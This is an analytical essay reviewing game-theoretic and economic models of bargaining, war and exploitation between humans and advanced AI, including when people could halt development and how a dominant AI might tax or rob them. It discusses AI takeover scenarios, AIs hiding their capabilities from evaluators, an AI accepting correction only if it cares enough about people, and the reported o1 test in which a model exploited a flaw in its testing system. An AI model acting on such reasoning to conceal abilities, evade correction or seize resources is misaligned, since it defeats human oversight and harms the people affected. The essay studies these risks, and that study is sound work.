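Goldstein expects AI to gain power in several ways. Developers improve their systems fairly predictably by adding data and computing power, but sometimes a larger model suddenly succeeds at tasks that smaller ones could not do. If AI systems also improve other AI systems, each improvement could speed up the next. None of these findings measures p, the AI's chance of winning a war, so the size of any jump in it remains a guess.

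He supports the argument with historical cases, such as Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Such cases show that states do act on this motive, but not how often it leads to war, because the list leaves out sudden shifts that passed peacefully.

Some deals would themselves shift power between humans and an AI. The AI would grow stronger if it won the right to improve itself, or weaker if it accepted an off switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power to the AI.

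Fearon generally doubts that opponents cannot divide what they are fighting over. They can pay each other, link the dispute to another one, take turns or even draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006), another political scientist, argues that disputes over things that seem indivisible are really commitment problems. That seems right for the off switch. Humans could offer an AI a lot of computing in return for accepting an off switch, but once it had accepted, it would have to trust them to keep providing it.

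A large advantage from striking first creates a commitment problem even if neither side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI would win 60 per cent of the time if it attacked first and 40 per cent if humans did, and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of a tenth of the prize. Each side then needs at least half the prize to be willing to wait, so only an even split prevents an attack. With any larger first-strike advantage, no deal is stable. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself, even in 1914, but he thinks it can make other causes more dangerous by leaving fewer possible deals.

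Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, we can use the bargaining model to identify dangerous situations between humans and AI, but not to predict which of them would end in war.

### Halting development instead of fighting

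Goldstein proposes preventing dangerous shifts in power by limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. Mohseni models the option of stopping development completely. In this model, humans and the AI make one agreement now and another after the AI has become more capable and needs humans less. Humans can keep the first agreement in place by halting development before the second.

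Mohseni proves that humans will halt AI development whenever the later agreement would give them less than today's, even if continuing could make both sides better off. For example, suppose today's agreement gives humans 60 and the AI 40. Further development would raise the total to 1,000, but the AI would be in such a strong position that humans would get only 50. Humans therefore halt development, and both sides miss outcomes they would have preferred, such as 100 for humans and 900 for the AI.

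A credible early promise from the AI prevents the loss. If the AI can bind itself now to leave humans 100, they let development continue. Whenever halting is wasteful, some later division must be at least as good as halting for both sides and better for one of them. An AI that can commit itself will choose such a division, because otherwise humans will halt.

In practice, the promise would have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever was enforcing it. Its terms would also depend on who had more bargaining power when the two sides made it. Mohseni concludes that the best time to make such a deal is while humans can still halt, and compares the situation to the commitment problem Fearon described.

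If the AI cares enough about people, no promise is necessary, but a moderate amount of care can make wasteful halts more common. Mohseni's worked example varies how independent the AI becomes and how much bargaining power it gains. When the AI gives human welfare no weight, humans halt wastefully in 65 per cent of the combinations. At a weight of 0.8 out of 1, this rises to 86 per cent, because humans already have such a good agreement that they have more to lose by going on. The figure falls to 43 per cent at a weight of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. These percentages depend on the combinations Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. The weights also depend on the units used for each side's payoff.

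In the model, humans are a single player who can stop AI development. But if several countries or companies were developing AI, each might continue because it expected the others to, even if all of them would rather stop. Humans may also miss the right moment to stop, because an AI can hide how capable it has become.

### How a limited war could become total

Goldstein's remaining cause of war is more about escalation than the decision to fight. He describes a stag hunt in which each side chooses between limited and total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only for a side that is at least 50 per cent sure the other will also hold back.

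Human enemies have often limited their fighting by relying on focal points, which are options so obvious that each side expects the other to choose them. Goldstein takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose examples include coastlines and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Armies also distinguish soldiers from civilians, and each side knows that if it kills the other's civilians, its own may be killed in return.

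Many of these lines might not exist in a war with an AI. The AI might have no civilians, cities or territory, and its data centres might be in human cities. Even a tit-for-tat policy requires some idea of what counts as an equivalent response.

One reason to doubt that this would matter much is Fearon's view that two sides in a stag hunt should be able to solve their problem by talking, which AI systems can do. But some of Goldstein's examples involve more than a failure to coordinate. Humans spare enemy cities, for example, partly to protect their own. If the AI has nothing comparable that humans could spare or destroy, talking will not give it a reason to spare human cities.

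His proposed remedies try to create such a reason. One, borrowed from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a price list that matches each human city with a cluster of the AI's computers. Another is to give AI systems territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that any fighting could centre on its borders. Territory would give an AI something to lose, but it could also give it a secure base from which to grow. That growth could shift power in a way that makes war more likely.

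### Would a far stronger AI bargain at all?

A common objection is that a vastly superior AI would not bargain with humans. Goldstein largely agrees, so he limits his model to cases where the two sides are roughly evenly matched, though he thinks this covers a wide range of capabilities.

Outside that range, if the AI is certain to win, p is 1 and by Fearon's formula humans can get no more than a, the loss that war would impose on the AI. If they could destroy 5 per cent of the prize's value to the AI, they could demand at most 5 per cent of the prize. As that loss approaches zero, so does the largest share that humans can demand. This applies even if the two sides never hold talks because, as Mohseni points out, a bargaining model requires only that each side can affect the other's payoff.

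Critics can also reasonably doubt that rough parity would last long, since Goldstein's own reasons for expecting sudden jumps suggest that AI could pass through it quickly. But the argument about shifting power needs parity only at the beginning. In the two-period example, humans fight when the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning because they expect that chance to rise to 90 per cent. If the period of parity is shorter, the model applies for less time, but war during that time is more likely.

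This assumes that humans see the change coming. If an AI went from weak to overwhelming before anybody noticed, humans would have no chance to fight or halt while they still had the advantage. How they fared would then depend on what the AI still needed from them and how much it cared about them.

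## What keeps people well off once the AI no longer needs them?

Mohseni quantifies how much a far stronger AI would have to need people, or care about them, to keep them better off than they were before AI.

### The model

Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and materials available. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. In Mohseni's worked examples, the human payoff is

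1 − e^(−sx),

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before the AI existed, humans had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. This is the pre-AI baseline. The AI raises s, since better technology lets people live well on less. The share that restores the baseline, x_h, is 1/s. If the AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before.

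The AI uses its own share to pursue its goal. Its capability, κ, is the output it gets from each unit of resources at full productivity. To be fully productive, it must leave humans a minimum share, enough to sustain the work, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of full productivity it keeps if it leaves them less. An AI with θ = 0 can produce nothing without people, and one with θ = 1 does just as well without them.

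Alignment, α, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the AI puts on the human payoff. The rest of the weight goes to its own output.

### The most an AI would pay for human help

An AI with α = 0 gives people resources only to keep itself productive. If it keeps everything, it produces κθ. If it gives humans a share x that is at least the minimum, it produces κ(1 − x). It therefore gains from a deal only when

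κ(1 − x) > κθ, which simplifies to x < 1 − θ.

People rise above the baseline only if x is greater than x_h, so both sides can gain only if 1 − θ is greater than x_h. (It also has to be greater than the minimum share, which is 0.05 in Mohseni's main examples and in the illustrations here.)

With x_h at 0.25, trade can be enough only while θ is below 0.75. At θ = 0.5, the AI would give up as much as half of all resources to keep people's help, which is twice what they need. At θ = 0.8, it would give up at most a fifth, so even the best negotiation would leave people with a payoff of about 0.55, 13 per cent below the baseline.

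Capability doesn't affect this condition because it multiplies both sides. With θ = 0.5 and κ = 10, the AI makes 5 alone and 7 under a deal that gives humans 30 per cent. With κ = 1,000, it makes 500 alone and 700 under the same deal, so it has the same reason to accept. Greater capability therefore doesn't weaken people's position in trade unless it also makes the AI more independent.

Humans may also be able to harm the AI if talks fail. Let γ be the output it would lose, as a fraction of its full output. The AI then accepts any share below 1 − θ + γ, so an AI that does not care about people will leave them above the baseline only if

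1 − θ + γ > x_h.

At θ = 0.8, a γ of 0.1 raises the most the AI would give up from 0.2 to 0.3, which is enough to keep people well off. But the AI would give this up only to avoid harm. It would be better off if people had never existed, because it would produce 80 per cent of its full output without them and less than 75 per cent with them.

γ measures the harm humans can do relative to what the AI can produce, so if that harm stays fixed, γ falls as the AI becomes more capable. If humans can destroy 10 units of output, γ is 0.1 for an AI with κ = 100 but 0.01 for one with κ = 1,000. To keep the same leverage, humans would have to become more dangerous as fast as the AI became more productive.

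### Why people can fall below the baseline sooner

Even if an AI had enough resources to pay people well, it might not have to. Mohseni uses the Nash bargaining solution to predict the terms of a deal. This solution picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points, which are what each side would get without a deal. The model weights each side's gain by its bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make binding commitments.

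Suppose again that x_h is 0.25 and θ is 0.5, and that people would lose half of their pre-AI welfare if talks failed. With equal bargaining power, they get about 26 per cent of resources, just over what they need. If the AI has 70 per cent of the bargaining power, people get about 20 per cent and fall below the baseline. The AI could have given them 50 per cent in either case.

An AI with all the bargaining power would give people only the least they would accept, or the least that keeps them working if that is more. In this example people would accept half of the baseline, so they would get half, even from an AI that could produce nothing without them. Being indispensable does not help people much if they would lose too much from a breakdown to risk one.

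In one of Mohseni's simulations, as θ rises, the AI gains independence and bargaining power, and people stand to lose more if talks fail. Trade could in principle keep people above the baseline until θ reached 0.67, but they fall below it when θ is only about 0.34. Across 16,384 combinations of assumptions that Mohseni also tested, a deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62 per cent, but they reached one in only 37 per cent. These figures show that bargaining power can matter a lot, though they are not probabilities.

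### How much would the AI have to care?

If θ is 1 and humans can do the AI no harm, everything they hold is a loss to an AI that pursues only its own goal. Only care can then keep them above the baseline. To give people the share x_h, the AI sacrifices κx_h of output, and they gain 0.632. It prefers this to keeping everything only if

α × 0.632 > (1 − α) × κx_h, which means α > κx_h/(κx_h + 0.632).

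If x_h is 0.25, the AI needs an α of at least 0.80 when κ is 10 and at least 0.98 when κ is 100. These minimums apply however the two sides bargain. An AI with all the bargaining power would need a slightly higher α, about 0.87 and 0.99 respectively, because it stops giving once it values the next bit of output more than the benefit to people.

The requirement of 0.98 depends on the units used for human welfare. If welfare ran from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the same AI making the same choices would need an α of only 0.28. Mohseni acknowledges this and relies only on the trend. In any units, the required α approaches 1 as κ grows, provided that the AI's appetite for resources grows too.

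An AI's care for people would also protect them less if it were aimed at the wrong thing. The AI might learn to value a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. Suppose an AI has α = 0.98, but only half of what it values in people changes with their actual welfare. By Mohseni's formula, it treats them like an AI with α = 0.96. At κ = 100, that is too low to keep people above the baseline, whereas an α of 0.98 that fully tracked their welfare would be just enough if the two sides agreed on suitable terms.

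### Does comparative advantage protect people?

Many economists would object that people will always have something to trade. A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make while giving up less of other things than other producers would, so everybody has one in something, even if an AI is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith applies this to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 blog post that he reposted with clarifications in 2026. In his example, a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value by doing a doctor's work for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. Using it to treat the patient would give up $1,000 of value, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human doctor.

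Smith argues that cheaper computing would not change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it. He seems right that people would still have useful work, but that would not guarantee them good pay. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that wages move towards the value of what the computing needed to do the same work could produce elsewhere. For example, if the computing that could do an hour of a lawyer's work would otherwise earn $3, the lawyer would still have a comparative advantage and a job, but nobody would have a reason to pay much more than $3 for that hour.

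Other models support this distinction between having work and earning a living from it. In a simulation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), even a minimal form of human-level AI cuts specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90 without reducing employment. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that pay could fall below what people need to survive. Restrepo also finds that workers' share of income approaches zero, but this alone doesn't make them poor, since a tiny share of an enormous economy could still be a lot.

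People's leverage could disappear even if many of them kept their jobs. Restrepo suggests that AI may never take over much of today's work, because that work is not essential to growth (Fortune, 2026). If so, an AI would lose little if people stopped doing it. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage means only that θ is below 1. If θ is 0.9 and x_h is 0.25, people still add something to the AI's output, but the AI will give them at most a tenth of all resources. That leaves them at about half of the baseline. They might get less if groups of people undercut each other to supply the AI.

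Gains from comparative advantage also depend on both parties still being there to trade. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but Smith points out that cars made city land and human labour too valuable to use for keeping horses. Humans and AI both need energy. If AI owners can turn more energy into more computing, they might bid up the price of energy so far that people can't afford food.

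Smith therefore claims only that comparative advantage protects people if something that only AI needs, such as chips, is in short supply. He thinks this is plausible because the cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. He also expects governments to intervene before people starve, and presents the 2026 repost as an argument for limiting the land and energy that data centres can use. But people would then depend on governments still being able to restrain AI and its owners.

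### When people are cheap to keep

Growth might make the problem easier by shrinking the share that people need. The next table illustrates this with Mohseni's formulas. The last column gives the minimum alignment when κ is 100, the AI is fully independent and humans cannot harm it.

| Productivity in human hands (s) | Share people need (x_h) | Trade can suffice while θ is below | Minimum α at full independence |
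|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Growth helps because trade protects people for longer, and because an AI needs to care less about them once trade no longer protects them. If s kept pace with κ, even an AI with all the bargaining power would need an α of only about 0.73, whether s and κ were both 100 or both 1,000. How much growth can help depends on biology as well as technology, because people will always need some food, land and energy.

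But an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to give them resources, however little they need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI capturing all the rest would give up almost nothing by sparing it. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Being able to afford it easily doesn't give Arnault a reason to hand it over.

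An AI that cared even slightly about people might keep them well off if doing so took very few resources. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or roughly 800 gigawatts for everyone, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He accepts that an AI that wanted to preserve people could easily do so, but he argues that developers do not know how to make an AI want this, and that the size of the solar system does not make up for the lack of that wish.

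### Satiable and insatiable goals

Mohseni's claim that alignment must become nearly perfect depends on the AI's goal being insatiable, meaning that as the AI grows more capable, the value of each extra unit of resources to the AI keeps rising relative to its value to people. Making as many paperclips as possible is an insatiable goal, but an AI that aimed to make only a thousand would soon have all the resources it could use.

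The results depend heavily on the assumption that the value of the AI's output grows with capability. In Mohseni's simulations, about 42 per cent of the combinations required an α of 0.9 or more under this assumption, and none did without it. The condition for trade is the same in both cases.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect AIs to have insatiable goals. A company whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. An easygoing AI might also create harder-working successors, because delegating takes less effort than doing the work itself. And if training gives an AI a hundred goals, there is probably at least one that a little more energy would always help it achieve.

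As evidence that training already pushes this way, he cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. When the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, the model found a flaw in the testing system, started a new copy of the program and ordered it to print the answer. This shows how persistently a model can pursue a task, but a persistent AI need not want ever more. It could try extremely hard to make a thousand paperclips and then stop. The argument about commercial pressure is stronger, though it shows only that companies want AI to do ever more work, not that the AI will want ever more resources for itself.

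A satiable AI could still conflict with people over control. If people value being able to correct the AI, and correction would stop it from reaching its goal, it will accept correction only if it cares about them enough. Suppose control has 20 per cent of the weight in people's payoff, and the AI expects to achieve 80 per cent of its goal's maximum value. If full control gave people a 10 per cent chance of correcting the AI, an AI with all the bargaining power would let them keep that control only if α, which measures how much it cares about them, were at least about 0.29. If the chance were 50 per cent, α would have to be at least about 0.67. Better oversight therefore requires a more caring AI, unless people can impose that oversight. This result doesn't depend on the AI's capability, but it assumes that no amount of consumption could make up for losing all control.

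### An AI that leaves people alone

An AI that had no use for people might ignore them. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a 2024 forum post, Matthew Barnett argues that as people lose influence, AIs will find it easier to harm them but will also have less to gain from doing so. He compares people in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in anyone else's way. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, other people might have a reason to oppose them.

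Mohseni accepts part of this. If the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, they would lose nothing when talks failed, and would stay at the baseline even if they had no leverage and the AI didn't care about them. But an AI can hurt people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. Barnett considers a similar worry, that AIs might treat people as people treat wild animals, which lose their homes when somebody clears a forest. He doubts this will happen. The hunter-gatherer comparison doesn't settle the matter, since many hunter-gatherers lost their land to people who wanted it and had nothing against them.

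In the discussion below the post, a critic argues that bargaining with such AIs would amount to extortion. As war became less risky for the AIs and people had less to offer, each deal would be worse than the last, until the AIs offered only a painless death. Barnett replies that even then people would probably be no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI makes the whole economy so much richer. He expects people to get at least a comfortable retirement, but acknowledges that he hasn't fully defended this view.

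A richer economy isn't enough to support Barnett's conclusion, because an increase in total wealth does not determine who gets it. The outcome depends on how much people could keep without a deal. The comfortable retirement he describes would be quite plausible if people's property were secure, but the critic's argument would be much stronger if an AI could take that property whenever it liked.

### Property and law

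Several optimistic forecasts assume that people's property will be secure. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation could push wages below subsistence, but expect most people to be much better off because people also earn money from investments. The essay was published on the blog of Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation. Mohseni cites a similar view from the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2009 that people could live on income from what they own, as long as humans and AI accepted the same laws.

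One difficulty is that many people own very little. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for public shares. The paper recommends giving everyone a stake in capital such as computers and robots, or taxing that capital to fund a basic income. These policies could spread the gains widely, but the paper recommends them for a world in which AI is aligned with humans, and it doesn't explain how a government would tax an AI that could refuse to pay.

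In Mohseni's model, law protects people from an AI that doesn't care about them only by penalising violations. If the AI is fully independent of people and they need a quarter of all resources, the courts must be able to deprive it of more than a quarter of its full output. A fine that rose with the AI's output would remain large enough on paper, but if people could no longer collect it themselves, they would depend on whoever could.

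Barnett and his critic also disagree about why people obey laws. The critic argues that law works today because nearly everybody, including police officers and judges, wants to follow shared norms, and that AIs without that motive, including the enforcers, would look for ways around every rule. Barnett replies that people adopted property and contract law because it helped them cooperate, and that rational AIs with similar problems would have a similar reason to adopt it. He may be right about parties who need each other, but the benefits of cooperation give AIs less reason to extend the same protection to people who have nothing left to offer them.

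### What Mohseni assumes without proving

The leverage condition follows from the definitions, but the prediction that people will eventually fail to meet it depends on Mohseni's assumption that more capable AI will need humans less and be harmed less by them. Mohseni also assumes that the AI's bargaining power will grow and that people will stand to lose more if talks fail.

History gives some reason to doubt that AI will become fully independent. Automation has replaced human tasks for centuries, but people have kept finding new ones. Smith notes that digital marketing was not a job in 1950, and that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. If new tasks that only people can do keep appearing, θ may never reach 1. However, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which lists checking AI's work and handling unprecedented situations among the remaining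 human strengths, calls the second "strictly provisional", because machines may learn to measure and simulate what people now judge by intuition.

Biology offers examples of very unequal partnerships that lasted. Most complex cells still contain mitochondria, which were once independent organisms and now supply the cells with energy. But Mohseni points to *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe that lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. Domesticated animals have also survived alongside a stronger partner, though on terms their owners set. These cases show that dependence can hold a partnership together for a very long time. They are weak evidence about people, who can foresee the danger, own property and make laws.

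The model also simplifies how AI depends on people. The AI's productivity falls all at once if people receive less than the minimum share, and it gains nothing by paying them more than that. If better-paid people did better work, even an AI with a strong bargaining position might choose to pay more than the minimum.

Mohseni gives no estimate of θ for any real AI system, but recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires people. Capability tests don't measure this, and they may become less reliable if humans use them to decide which systems to halt. Suppose an AI values being allowed to continue at 10, and evaluators catch 60 per cent of the systems that hide their abilities. Hiding is then worth 4 to the AI on average, so it gains by hiding if the drawbacks amount to less than 4. Mohseni proves that in such cases, if highly capable AIs are not too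 common, every highly capable AI hides its abilities in any equilibrium without random choices, whether or not it is aligned. An AI's dependence on people may be harder to hide, since humans can see for themselves who runs the power stations and builds the chips.

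## How would a single dominant AI treat people?

A single AI that nobody could punish, resist or escape could take everything people have. If it still gained from their work, whether it did so would depend on what it expected to take from them later. Economists have long studied the same question about human rulers.

### Roving and stationary bandits

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit whose army moved from place to place. The economist Olson (1993) set out to explain in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* why people would prefer a bandit who stays and taxes them to one who keeps moving.

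A roving bandit takes everything because he will be gone by the next harvest. People who expect such raids have little reason to grow or build anything, so they and the bandits both end up poor. A stationary bandit steals from the same people every year, and he collects more in the long run if he takes only part of what they make. He also gains by keeping other thieves out and by preventing murder, since every subject pays tax. Olson calls this stake in the subjects' future output an encompassing interest. He compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, though ranchers also send cattle to slaughter.

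Suppose people produce 1 unit when nobody taxes them and 1 − t units when a ruler takes a fraction t of their output. The ruler collects t(1 − t), which is largest when t is 0.5. Output then falls to 0.5, and the ruler and the people each get 0.25. A ruler who tried to take 90 per cent would collect only 0.09.

This ruler will also spend money on people when it pays. At a tax rate of one half, it receives half of any increase in output, so it will build a road that costs 1 if the road raises output by more than 2. It won't build one that raises output by 1.8, even though the ruler and its subjects together would gain. It also has no financial reason to help anyone who will never produce anything taxable, such as people too old or ill to work.

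### When several rulers are worse than one

Now suppose three rulers tax the same people, and each sets its rate independently. If two take a quarter each, output is 1/2 − t when the third takes t, and the third collects the most by also taking a quarter. The same is true for each ruler, so this is an equilibrium. Together they take three quarters, and output falls to 1/4, half of what it was under one ruler.

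| Independent rulers | Combined tax rate | Output | Rulers' combined revenue | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Each ruler that raises its rate keeps all the extra revenue but bears only part of the loss from lower output. As the number of rulers grows, the combined rate approaches 100 per cent and output approaches zero, as happens under Olson's roving bandits.

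*Corruption* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) applies this reasoning to officials who take bribes. It argues that corruption is very high under weak governments that don't control their own agencies, because each agency sets its bribes to maximise its own income and ignores the effect on what the others can collect. It also argues that bribes do more economic damage than taxes because officials have to keep them secret. An AI that nobody can challenge would not need secrecy, so it could take the same amount openly and do less harm.

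People would benefit if the three rulers colluded. If each agreed to take a sixth, for a combined rate of one half, each would collect 1/12 instead of 1/16, and people would keep four times as much as before. One ruler could cheat by raising its rate to a third, which would bring it 1/9 until the others responded. If their response would be to abandon the agreement for good, the agreement would hold as long as each ruler had a discount factor of at least 4/7. Three patient AIs could therefore treat people much as a single AI would.

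This argument against having several rulers applies only where they tax the same people. If each ruler has its own territory, nobody pays twice, and Thompson argues that people do even better if they can move between territories.

### Would the AI tax people or rob them?

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026), a revision of his 2025 paper, applies Olson's idea to an AI that has no effective rival and gives human welfare no weight. Humans can neither punish it nor leave, so they make no choices in this game. In each period, the AI can buy their zinc, steal all of it, or tax them by taking some and leaving enough that they keep producing. Buying is always worse for the AI than taxing, so it chooses between taxing and stealing.

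Let S be what the AI gets from its first theft, T the tax it can collect each period, and s what it can take in each period after a theft, when people have less reason to produce zinc. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and T is larger than s. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ) to the AI, and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the AI needs a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5 to choose taxing over stealing. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and stealing is worth 28. At δ = 0.2, taxing is worth 7.5 and stealing is worth 10.5, so the AI steals.

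People are protected here because they produce much less after a theft. If the AI could still take 5 per period from them instead of 2, it would need a discount factor of at least 0.8 to prefer taxing to stealing. If it could force them to work and take 7, which is more than the tax, it would do better by stealing however patient it was. Thompson applies the same logic to his AI that enslaves people, but an AI that can force people to work has to provide only what keeps them productive, while one that taxes them has to leave them enough that they choose to work.

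Thompson also assumes that production never recovers after a theft. If it returned to normal after one poor period, the AI could steal 10, take 2 while people recovered, and then steal 10 again. This beats collecting 6 in tax every period for any discount factor below 1. If recovery took two poor periods, the AI would tax only if its discount factor were at least about 0.62. People tend to rebuild after plunder because they have to eat, and this makes it more profitable to plunder them again.

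Another objection is that dictators often don't behave like Olson's careful tax collector. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complains that much of Olson's argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and he names Stalin and Mao as real stationary bandits. Thompson would reply that an AI is likely to economise, because wasting resources would set back almost any goal. An AI may well fit the assumption better than Mao did. But an AI that wants paperclips would maximise paperclips rather than tax revenue, and it would protect the people it taxes only while that was the most efficient way to get paperclips.

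### How long does the AI expect to rule?

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can back itself up. Most of its existence lies in the future, so he thinks it will give the future a lot of weight. This is plausible, though an AI could last for ever and still have only short-term goals.

An AI could also survive without staying in power. Olson points out that a ruler who expects to lose power soon gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax he could still collect on it. Suppose a factory is worth 100 and pays 15 a year in tax. Ignoring discounting, an AI that expects to rule for ten years would collect 150 in tax, so it leaves the factory alone, while one that expects only five years would collect 75, so it takes the factory. A ruler who expects no future in power behaves like a roving bandit again.

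In Thompson's game, if an AI that loses power gets nothing afterwards, a chance q of losing power in each period has the same effect as impatience, because it multiplies the discount factor by 1 − q. With δ = 0.9 and the original payoffs, the AI keeps taxing unless q is above about 44 per cent. If the tax were worth only 3 per period instead of 6, a 3 per cent chance would be enough to make it steal. A dominant AI might fear a human revolt, a rival or its own successor. So resistance with little chance of success could make people's lives worse, by giving the AI a reason to take what it can now.

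History supports Olson's argument about time horizons. He describes countless confiscations, unpaid debts and debased currencies under rulers who needed money quickly, and he knows of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property and contracts. Countries have sometimes grown very fast under a strong dictator with unusually good policies, but the growth lasted for only one or two rulers. An AI that never died might avoid the succession problem, but not if newer versions with different goals kept replacing it.

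Some researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the near future, because these would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this may backfire, since a powerful short-sighted AI would steal from people where a patient one would tax them. Both claims can be true because they apply at different stages. In Saklakov's model of shutdown, impatience makes an AI less likely to attempt a takeover, while in Thompson's model it makes the AI's rule harsher once it is in charge. Which effect matters more depends on how likely a short-sighted AI is to gain that much power.

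### Can an AI with no rival make a promise?

People invest less if they fear that a ruler will seize the results. Suppose a farmer can build an irrigation system for 4 units that would add 3 units to the harvest in each of the next five years. At a tax rate of one half, the farmer would keep 7.5 of the extra 15 units, so building is worthwhile. But if the farmer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the AI will seize everything after the first year, the expected return falls to 1.5 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.9, and the farmer doesn't build. An AI that never intended to seize anything would still lose 7.5 units in tax because the farmer didn't trust it.

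Thompson suggests that even a misaligned AI might limit its own power to avoid such losses. It could fix its tax rates in advance, cap its share, or follow a set procedure before taking anything. Human rulers have sometimes done this to encourage investment.

But Olson explains why an absolute ruler finds it hard to make such a promise believable. If an independent judge could enforce the promise against the ruler, the ruler would not be absolute. The AI's dominance gives it an interest in people's output, but also lets it break its word. A reputation for keeping promises would help only while the AI expected to need people's trust again. The AI might also find technical ways to bind itself that no king had, such as changing its own goals in a way people could check, but nobody has shown how to do this for an AI much cleverer than the people checking it.

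### Selling to the AI on credit

Thompson then considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything from people, perhaps because many strong AIs have a weak claim to the same zinc. Such an AI has no encompassing interest to restrain it, but Thompson points out that it can't steal zinc that people have not yet produced. He adapts this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

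People move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. They foresee this and produce only what they need for themselves. The AI can steal the little they have, ignore them and do something else, or pay now for zinc that they will produce later. Let E be the value of that trade to the AI, I the value of ignoring people, and β its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. The AI pays in advance if

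β ≥ I/E.

For example, if E is 6 and I is 3, the AI pays when β is at least 0.5. At β = 0.9, the trade is worth 5.4 to the AI, so it pays. At β = 0.4, the trade is worth only 2.4, so the AI ignores people and they stay at subsistence.

One attraction of this strategy is that people don't have to organise it. A strike can fail because each striker gains by going back to work while the others hold out. Here, nobody gains by producing a surplus that the AI will steal. People might still compete to offer the AI better terms, which would leave them with less.

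The deal also works only if people deliver the zinc after the AI pays. Thompson argues that they will, because otherwise the AI will take what little they have. But his payoffs leave out the effort of producing the zinc. If that effort lowered people's payoff by 4 and the AI could take only 3 from them for breaking their promise, they would take the money and stop working. The AI would foresee this and not pay.

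The AI might also take its payment back once it had the zinc. Thompson's game rules this out by ending when people deliver. In practice, people would be safer accepting medicines, which they can use at once, than machines, which the AI could repossess. The game also doesn't let the AI threaten to hurt people who refuse to produce a surplus. If it could threaten them credibly, it might get the zinc without paying.

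The credit game also depends on a change in the AI's preferences. In the monopoly game, Thompson ranks buying as the AI's worst option, below even stealing from people who have almost stopped producing. In the credit game, he ranks it second, behind only stealing a full surplus. He argues that stealing a tiny output ranks below ignoring people because the AI has better uses for its time and computing, but he doesn't explain why buying becomes so much more attractive. If buying were still worth less to the AI than stealing a tiny output, it would also be worth less than ignoring people, so I/E would be above 1 and no AI would pay in advance, however patient it was.

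### Does each step leave people worse off?

Thompson says that human welfare worsens at each step from punishable AIs to competing ones, then to a monopoly, and finally to an AI with no long-term stake in people. The last step is inconsistent with his own payoffs. If the AI in the credit game is patient enough, it pays for the zinc, and people receive their best possible payoff, the same as when a government can punish theft. Under a patient monopoly AI, people lose part of their output in every period and get nothing in return.

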